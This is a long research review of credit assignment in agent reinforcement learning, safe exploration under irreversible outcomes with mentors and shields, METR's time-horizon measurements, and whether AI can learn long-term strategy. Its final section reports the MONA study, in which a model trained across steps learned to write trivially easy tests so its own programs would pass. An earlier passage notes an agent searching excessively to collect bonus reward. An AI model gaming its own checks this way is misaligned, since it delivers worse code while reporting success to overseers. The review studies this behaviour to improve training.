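SUPO is the best comparison for measuring the effect of better credit assignment, because agents in both methods write summaries. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 10.1 and 8.5 points. Comparing Self-Credit with GRPO would overstate that effect, since summaries alone added about four points.

Extra credit can hurt performance when parts of the method are removed. Without the penalties for repeated failures, both models did worse than with SUPO's equal credit. The smaller model searched too much, probably to collect more of the bonus, and didn't learn to commit to an answer. It also did worse than with equal credit when the method used citations without comparing attempts.

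The test set has only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points, and the lead over ECHO is about five questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one. Yin and colleagues trained each main method three times, which reduces the role of luck in training but not the uncertainty from the small test set. Self-Credit also beat the strongest alternative by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench with the small Gemma model.

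### What a log can reveal about an action's effect

Most of these methods estimate credit from recorded episodes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives two formal results about when such estimates can show what an action caused. The effect of an action is the difference it makes compared with some replacement:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\text{original action}) - R(\text{replacement}) \mid \text{same earlier state}\,\right]$$

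If researchers restore the same state before each trial, try both actions, and let the same policy continue under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. The value of $\Delta$ depends on the replacement action. A search may increase the reward a lot compared with doing nothing, but very little compared with a similar search. $\Delta$ also depends on which policy continues, since a weak agent may fail to take advantage of a good earlier action.

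Restoring a state requires more than the text, because a website may have changed or a file that the agent edited may not appear in the log. Feeding the same text back into a reasoning model doesn't necessarily restore its exact internal state either, which can add noise to the credit for individual tokens. The survey recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their results vary.

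Without restoration, a log may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, the log shows the same history every time, and every episode succeeds. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines which action the agent takes. This could happen if the log left out a screenshot that the agent saw. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

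| Hidden bit | Action taken | Reward seen | World A, action 0 | World A, action 1 | World B, action 0 | World B, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 would always succeed and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 has an effect of +1/2. In world B, the effect is −1/2. The agent always takes the action that works, so the log never contains failures, and more episodes wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds. Restoring an episode in which the hidden bit was 1 and trying action 0 would distinguish them, because action 0 fails there in world A and succeeds in world B.

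Ordinary training usually avoids this extreme case. A language model chooses its actions partly at random, based on the text it sees, so hidden facts about the environment can influence its choices only through that text. If the log contains all of the text, comparing enough episodes gives an action's correct effect on average. The risk of error is greater when a method ignores part of the history. GiGPO, for example, matches turns by the agent's current observation, but two agents can see the same page after different histories, and those histories may affect both what they do next and whether they succeed.

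Step scores can improve training even if they don't correctly measure each action's effect on the final reward. AgentPRM's critic scores and SPA-RL's progress estimates are predictions, which can be useful if they rate better actions higher often enough. Better performance after training therefore isn't evidence that the credits were right.

### How strong is the evidence?

The survey's author checked what 42 of the papers reported. Almost all of them compared their method with one that gives credit to whole episodes (40 papers) and tested what happened when they changed or removed the credit component (39). Other checks were much less common:

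| What the paper reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| A figure for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Still, extra computation or a lucky run could explain some of the published gains. The survey doesn't rank the methods by their results, because the models, tasks and budgets differ too much.

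The test episodes are also shorter than the tasks that motivate this work. According to the survey, researchers have evaluated current methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to more than 100. Yin and colleagues' later experiments had somewhat longer episodes, averaging 38 to 39 turns for Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and a larger one might need less help or be better at exploiting mistakes in the step rewards.

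*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a risk of using step-by-step signals both to train agents and to evaluate them, which researchers do increasingly as tasks get longer. If training and evaluation rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can learn to take steps that look good without finishing more tasks, and the evaluation won't detect it. The BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA scores are less vulnerable to this problem because they depend only on the final answer.

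Public evidence about leading developers covers only part of the question. DeepSeek's decision to drop process reward models is well documented, but it dates from January 2025 and concerned reasoning models, whose episodes don't involve dozens of tool calls. Researchers at Meta developed Self-Credit and tested it on other companies' Qwen and Gemma models. Their paper is evidence that Meta is studying the problem, but it doesn't show that Meta trains its own models this way.

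## Can trial and error prepare an agent for outcomes that cannot be repeated or undone?

Every credit assignment method works on episodes that have already happened. An outcome that never occurs in training produces no reward, so it cannot change the policy. If a delivery robot could fall down a staircase but never does so in training, it gets the same updates as if the fall were harmless. A learned model can predict some outcomes that nobody has observed, but only by combining events that did occur.

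Standard methods also assume that the agent can fail, reset and try again as often as it needs to. Three kinds of outcome cause trouble, each for a different reason:

- An irreversible outcome ends the agent's chance to use what it has learned. A robot that drives off a cliff gets a very informative reward but can't act on it.
- Some decisions come up only once, so the agent can't average over many attempts. In the early-choice problem, a single episode of each action gives right the higher return only 53% of the time, and an agent that plays just one episode has nothing to compare it with.
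- A very rare outcome may be survivable and repeatable, but training is likely to end before it happens.

The first serious accident at a new kind of power plant would combine all three.

### How many safe trials are enough?

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If each trial had a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the agent needs enough trials to make a clean record unlikely at that level of risk:

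$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the agent can conclude only that the risk is below about 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same and that later situations resemble the trials. Strictly, each training update produces a new policy, so the count of trials starts again from zero.

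With too few trials, an agent can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point each time but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs 100,000 points. On average, it loses 9 points per use. Yet an agent that takes it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing an accident, in which case it has only seen the shortcut gain points.

People may make a similar mistake. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses models in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. In one task with a rare loss of 10 points, such a model has fewer than five similar cases to draw on right after a loss, so it is likely to underweight the rare loss.

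The 30,000 trials concern one specified kind of failure. It is harder to estimate the total probability of everything that has not happened yet, which statisticians call the *missing mass*. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate it to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution of outcomes. A long record without surprises is evidence that surprises are rare, but we can't use it to reliably distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion without some assumption about how the probabilities of rare events tail off.

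### Two worlds that look alike

If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, those 30,000 trials would include about 30 failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery. A failure may also lead to a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward. The agent then gets no second attempt, and a simple argument shows that no learning method can guarantee good results.

The argument uses *regret*, the difference between the total reward the best policy would earn and the total the agent can expect. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

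Suppose an agent has a familiar action that pays half a point per step, and one action it has never tried. In world A, the untried action pays 1 point on that step and every step afterwards. In world B, it leads to a trap that pays nothing forever. The two worlds look identical until the agent tries the action, so the agent behaves the same way in both until then. If it has $T$ steps in total and tries the action after $\tau$ of them (with $\tau = T$ if it never does), its regret is

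$$\text{world A: } \frac{\tau}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{world B: } \frac{T-\tau}{2}$$

The two regrets add up to $T/2$ whatever the agent does, so in at least one of the worlds its regret is at least $T/4$, or 250 points over 1,000 steps. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average regrets add up to the same total. More time doesn't help either, because the agent can only tell the worlds apart by doing something it can't undo.

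*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two worlds with the same two actions. In the first, one action earns a reward of one point per step, and the other reduces the reward to zero permanently. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped. Every algorithm without prior knowledge has regret proportional to the number of steps in at least one of these worlds.

According to Kosoy, theorists usually avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the agent after each one or judge it only on how well it does from its current state. By that last standard, an agent in a trap performs well, because no policy could do better there. The guarantees described earlier, in which the number of episodes hardly depends on the horizon, also rely on resets.

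Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when agents train without resets. In one simulation, a robot arm learned to move an object on a table. As they gradually moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach on the floor rose from 10% to 95%. Agents trained with resets had no such failures at any distance from the edge.

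Small risks compound over many steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance per step of an irreversible mistake has only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. It has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on at successive steps, it would have a 50% chance of surviving forever. But an agent that can learn about the danger only by making the mistake can't learn to lower its risk, because the first mistake ends its learning.

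### Agents that try everything

Regret may seem too strict a test, since it penalises an agent forever for one early mistake. A more lenient test asks only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that pursuing even this more lenient standard is dangerous.

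They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if it passes the lenient test in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They proved that such an agent is certain to eventually either be destroyed or lose any real opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could usually find a way to destroy itself.

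The proof depends on the agent having to try everything again and again. Suppose it gives up on some sequence of actions after 50 attempts. In some possible environment, those 50 attempts go exactly as they did, but a 51st would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the 51st attempt fails the test in that environment. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

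One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing out on flying.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It also concerns agents that run forever and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Practical agents rule out many environments and usually stop exploring, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy themselves. But it shows that designers can't demand eventual optimality in every possible environment and also expect the agent to be safe.

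### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid the problem in the two-worlds argument if someone else already knows which actions are fatal. In Kosoy's method, the agent can let an advisor make any decision and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

Suppose the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time. In world A, the untried action is the best one, so the advisor will eventually take it. In world B, the advisor never will. If the agent asks 30 times and the advisor never takes that action, world A is unlikely, because the chance of this happening in world A is at most about 4%.

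Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The advisor never enters traps, so such an action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among those. If the agent's look-ahead grows 10,000-fold, the bound on its average loss per step falls tenfold, while the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold. The agent can do much better than its advisor, who might choose at random among safe actions. But the guarantee covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions.

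In larger environments the agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one in each round.

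They first show that even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. In their example, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the safe action can change from one tiny interval to the next, so the agent learns nothing about one interval from the mentor's answer in the interval beside it.

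Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent must also be able to *generalise locally*, meaning that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly advice gets worse with distance. Under these conditions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero as $T$ grows.

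*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The algorithm works out what an ordinary learner would do, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor for help.

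The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent asks a question on about 3% of steps if $n = 1$, 53% if $n = 10$ and 93% if $n = 100$. Halving that share at $n = 10$ would take about 4 million times as many steps. The algorithm also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

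Regret in this paper means the shortfall compared with the mentor, not the best policy. If the mentor never tries the unfamiliar action in world A, an agent that copies the mentor satisfies the guarantee but misses the better option. For some decisions, nobody is qualified to be the mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

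### Learning to recognise what can't be undone

An agent could instead learn which actions are irreversible and avoid them. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) infer this from the order of events. A glass is always whole before it is broken, while a bouncing ball is sometimes high before it is low and sometimes the reverse. They train a network on unlabelled data to put shuffled pairs of events back in order. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method treats the change as irreversible and either penalises the action or blocks it.

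Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, reports that with a suitable threshold, blocking actions judged irreversible let even a random policy balance a pole on a cart for the full 50,000 steps, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an agent penalized for irreversible moves got stuck less often. About half the levels require at least one such move, but the agent solved nearly all the levels, so the penalty didn't stop it from making irreversible moves when necessary.

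However, the order of events is an imperfect guide. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that once an object is lying on the floor, each moment looks just like the next, so the network can't distinguish a permanent failure from harmless rest. The network also has to learn from recorded events, so it can't learn that glass breaks if neither glass nor anything like it breaks in the data.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use human labels to train an agent, PAINT, to recognise irreversible states. PAINT gives these states the lowest possible value and asks a person to reset it when it seems to be stuck. Once a robot has entered an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too until someone intervenes, so a binary search can find the moment of failure in a sequence of 100,000 steps with about 17 labels.

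In two simulated tasks, putting down a mug and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. But PAINT still had to enter irreversible states to learn to recognize them, so it can reduce the number of such mistakes but can't prevent the first one. In a maze task, it learned more efficiently when it deliberately moved at random after getting stuck, because it then encountered more of these states. The mistakes were irreversible only for the robot, since a person could always pick up the mug.

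An agent may also recognise danger too late to avoid it. Shaik and Venkataraman built a "shield" that takes over when the estimated chance of recovery gets too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, it cut the failure rate from 63% to zero. On the table task it predicted falls very well, but at one of the hardest settings the object still fell 95% of the time, with or without the shield. Even a shield with perfect information did no better, because the object was already sliding towards the edge and the arm couldn't reach round to stop it.

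### What caution costs

Without a mentor or a reliable detector, an agent can avoid unfamiliar actions. This protects it in world B but leads to regret in world A. Such caution makes sense if the familiar options are safe and good enough, and if a disaster would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

Some agents become cautious without any special rule. Cohen and colleagues describe one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted reward. At each step, it can take an action that always gives half a point or try another that will give a full point from some unknown step onwards, or perhaps never. Trying the second action is worthwhile early on. After a failed try at step 100, the agent assigns a 99% probability to the action never giving a point, and the expected gain from another try is smaller than the reward it would give up. It never tries again, even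 in a world where the action would have given a full point from step 101 onwards.

Caution also had a drawback in Shaik and Venkataraman's navigation task. The shield with perfect information kept the agent out of the trap at every trap size, but the agent never reached its goal with the two largest traps. MoReFree, which plans with a learned model, eventually found a way to cross the trap at high speed, but it got caught while exploring.

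### When a new event resembles old ones

An agent usually knows something about an action it hasn't tried, but the two-worlds argument assumes it knows nothing. An event that never repeats exactly may still share most of its causes with events that happen every day. A driver can know that going over a particular cliff would be fatal without trying it, because experience with smaller falls, other cars and other heights makes world B far more likely than world A. The proof still holds, but it matters much less if the agent does badly only in a world that it has good reason to think unlikely.

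This works only if the agent's measure of similarity matches what determines the outcome. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity. In a real example, Shaik and Venkataraman found that detectors trained on camera images were very good at spotting irreversible states in familiar types of task, but did not carry over to tasks with a different structure, where failure looks different.

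*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes the same difficulty in organisations and discusses two ways to learn more from rare events. An organisation can study each event in more detail, including the decisions and smaller outcomes along the way, or consider events that almost happened or might have happened. For example, an airline that has had few crashes can also learn from its many near misses.

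Counting near misses can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that 1 in 100 near misses becomes a crash. To show that the risk of a crash is below 1 in 10,000, an airline then only has to show that near misses occur on fewer than 1 in 100 flights. That takes about 300 flights without a near miss, compared with 30,000 flights without a crash. But the ratio has to be estimated, and it may change. An agent trained to avoid near misses might eliminate the ones that would never have become crashes and leave the dangerous ones. A near miss can also be evidence either that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. March and colleagues caution that the methods organisations use don't guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

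Even plentiful experience can mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, which give accurate feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, relays two of Hogarth's examples. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether a forecast was right. An emergency room doctor may know just as much but often never learns what happened to patients after they left.

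*Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes the abstract of a later paper that describes the distinction using two settings, one in which people learn and one in which they use what they learned. Learning is reliable when the two match closely. In reinforcement learning, they can fail to match even with billions of steps of data. If every training episode ends before the harm appears, the agent is in the doctor's position, and further episodes make it more confident without making it more accurate. An agent whose shield blocks every suspicious action has a similar problem, because it never learns which of those actions would have been safe.

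## Can trained AI systems pursue strategies that pay off only after long lags?

Some decisions can be repeated and reversed but take months or years to show a result. A company that opens a second shop, for example, may not know for two years whether it was a good idea. An AI system could learn to make such decisions if its developers let it act, waited for the result and then rewarded it. It could also learn from short episodes and carry its skills over to longer projects, or it could reason from knowledge it already has. People often rely on existing knowledge too, and most start saving for retirement without having retired before.

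### Waiting for the result

Long episodes limit how often an agent can learn from a late reward. If the agent updates its policy only when an episode ends, it can make 12 updates a year with month-long episodes and about 52,000 with ten-minute ones. The table also shows how long 10,400 updates would take, the number DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

| Length of episode | Rounds per year | Time for 10,400 rounds |
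|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 72 days |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 14 months |
| 12 hours | 730 | 14 years |
| 1 month | 12 | 867 years |

As with the six-month episodes discussed earlier, running more copies in parallel produces more results per round but does not add rounds, and updating before an episode ends requires a signal other than the final result.

Developers could start a new batch of episodes every day, and after the first month some results would arrive daily. Each batch would still show how well the policy from a month earlier had worked. The agent would make hundreds of updates a year but have time for only 12 cycles of changing the policy, seeing the effect and building on it.

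Twelve rounds may be enough for an agent to learn some strategies. Suppose each round doubles the odds that the agent uses a good strategy. After 12 rounds the odds are 4,096 times as high, so an agent that used the strategy 1% of the time at the start now uses it 98% of the time. An agent that started at one in a million would still use it only 0.4% of the time. A language model could therefore learn from a few slow rounds to prefer a plan it already proposes occasionally, but probably not to develop a complicated plan in stages.

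A simulator can avoid the limit by running a year of trading in a few hours. However, the agent then learns how simulated customers behave, and if nobody knows how real customers will react after a year, the simulator's designers have to guess.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known evidence that agents can manage longer tasks comes from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. This figure averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

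METR's first version of the chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. By May 2026 its tasks had become too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

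The trend has also moved faster than informed forecasts. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

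METR's figure uses human completion time to measure a task's difficulty, not the delay before its reward. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. At five times human speed, a 40-hour task takes 8 hours, and a program can grade the result as soon as the agent finishes. The agent also gets feedback while it works. In METR's typical example of a long task, debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems. By contrast, a person can sign a ten-year lease in five minutes but may not find out for years whether it was a mistake.

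The time a task takes a human is also different from the number of steps it involves. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, and point out that the same model completes longer tasks when developers give it better surrounding software. Some of the growth in METR's figures may therefore have come from better tools and memory rather than from training. METR's horizons do show that agents can complete long chains of dependent work, since METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

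### How firm are the numbers?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

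Equal numbers of horizon doublings don't always represent equal progress. This matters more for comparisons with early models than for the recent trend, because current horizons are far above the flat stretch. Fithian recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

Another problem with longer tasks is that researchers often don't know how long people take to complete them. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most human times in the November suite are estimates too. The choice of statistical model also matters more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the best agents. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

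*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, unless METR happened to use more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

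### Judgement and real work

METR's original tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. The November update also tested work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

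However, the models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can barely pass and still not be worth using. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet tell how fast models are improving at them.

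These results mainly concern unclear feedback, although they are often taken as evidence about delayed feedback. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and choosing a research direction has both problems. Scoring a philosophical argument has only the first, because a researcher can grade the model's answer the same afternoon and the difficulty is deciding what a good answer is.

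*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks set by OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which gives some of the figures, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Inference code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of feedback can't explain that failure rate by itself.

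Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The gap had about tripled since June.

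The comparison is indirect because Naam's figures for those long horizons are scores on a general index of AI capability converted into METR's units, not METR measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of a company's internal tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%, even if the tasks took five minutes. Still, METR's researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The evidence therefore supports the direction of Naam's claim well, but not the exact size of the gap.

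### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses come closer to testing long-term strategy. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds and bargains with suppliers, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Those scores predate the current generation of models.

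A real shop proved harder to run. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and was too easily talked into discounts. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money.

Both tests require an agent to stay coherent over thousands of actions, which is an achievement. But a vending business gives quick feedback. If a price is too high, sales fall within days, and the agent can check its balance at any time. Few decisions early in the year have effects that appear only at the end. A year-long simulation, like a week-long programming task, can therefore test persistence more than it tests how well an agent handles delayed feedback.

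### The dispute over long-term strategy

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will have less of an advantage over people in long-term strategy than in short-term work, partly because feedback on long-term strategy is scarce. An AI system can play millions of games or write millions of programs and quickly learn how each turned out, but there are few examples of ten-year strategies and their results. Long-term outcomes are also hard for anyone to predict, so extra intelligence helps less. A better weather model can greatly improve tomorrow's forecast but will hardly improve a forecast of whether it will rain on a given day next year. People can also set the long-term goals themselves and use AI tools for the short-term work, which would reduce the advantage of an AI system that did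 both.

Cotra made a related argument in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She used the term *horizon length* for the amount of experience a model has to process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. The computation needed for training is then roughly

$$\text{number of samples} \times \text{horizon length} \times \text{computation per second of experience}$$

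In Cotra's model, a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much training compute if the other two factors stay the same. Her scenarios used horizons from about a second to about a billion seconds, or 32 years. The model allows for training on long horizons, but she gave them less weight than short and medium ones.

The opposing argument is that an agent rarely has to learn a long strategy as a single piece. Running a company for ten years involves noticing mistakes, judging people, keeping records and revising plans, all of which an agent can practise in episodes that last hours. If these skills transfer, the horizon that matters is the length of a practice episode rather than ten years. Kim and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, offer some support, because models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the same puzzles.

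Knowledge from text strengthens this case, because a language model's training data contain many records of actions and their delayed results. A model can learn that a company's decision in 1990 had ruined it by 2005 without waiting fifteen years. It can also combine facts about short periods into a long forecast, as in the example of the water pipes that nobody had watched for more than a year. *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time* similarly argues that METR's trend depends mostly on data. If so, a model may struggle with a long task because it has seen few examples like it, regardless of how long the delay is.

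But written records are a poor substitute for trying things. Companies that failed quietly leave fewer accounts than famous successes, and a history rarely shows what would have happened if the managers had chosen differently. These records also come from a world without AI systems and may be a poor guide to new technologies or to competitors who use the same models.

METR's trend fits the transfer argument, since horizons have grown tenfold a year and the number of week-long training rounds that developers can run cannot have grown nearly that fast. But the trend is not a clean test, because developers have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning over the same period and rarely publish how long their training episodes are. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice on longer tasks. For instance, KLong's training episodes lasted up to six hours, long enough to include much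 work that would take a person days.

The weak results on judgement only loosely fit Barak and Edelman's argument, because the problem in those tasks is the lack of a clear standard, not a delayed result. Their argument also concerns AI's advantage over people, who get little feedback too. A chief executive may see the results of only three or four long-term strategies in a career. A thousand copies of an AI system could observe a thousand strategies over the same five years and pool what they learned, which no person could do, though this would still be only one round of feedback.

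The two sides disagree most about decisions that can't be divided into familiar parts, such as predicting which research field will matter in ten years. Practice on short tasks can teach an agent to run experiments and write up the results, but it may not teach the agent which questions are worth asking. Neither METR's tasks nor the vending tests compare people and AI systems on such decisions, because that would require waiting for the outcomes.

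### What reward across steps teaches

When training credits an earlier action for a later reward, it can produce strategies that no single step would explain. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that wrote code in two steps. First, the model read a programming problem and wrote test cases, earning a reward if they were valid and correct. Then it wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The first reward did not measure how thoroughly the tests covered the problem.

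Ordinary reinforcement learning trained each step on its own reward plus any later rewards. The model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. If the problem is to decide whether a number is prime, for example, a model could test only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass. The measured reward rose during training, but the programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

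The alternative method, MONA, stops the later reward from reinforcing the earlier step. The two objectives for an action at step $i$ are

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

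This result is good evidence that rewarding a model across steps causes it to learn multi-step strategies, because easy tests help the model only through the reward for the later program. The delay was only one step, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far back such learning can reach. It also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model than current ones.

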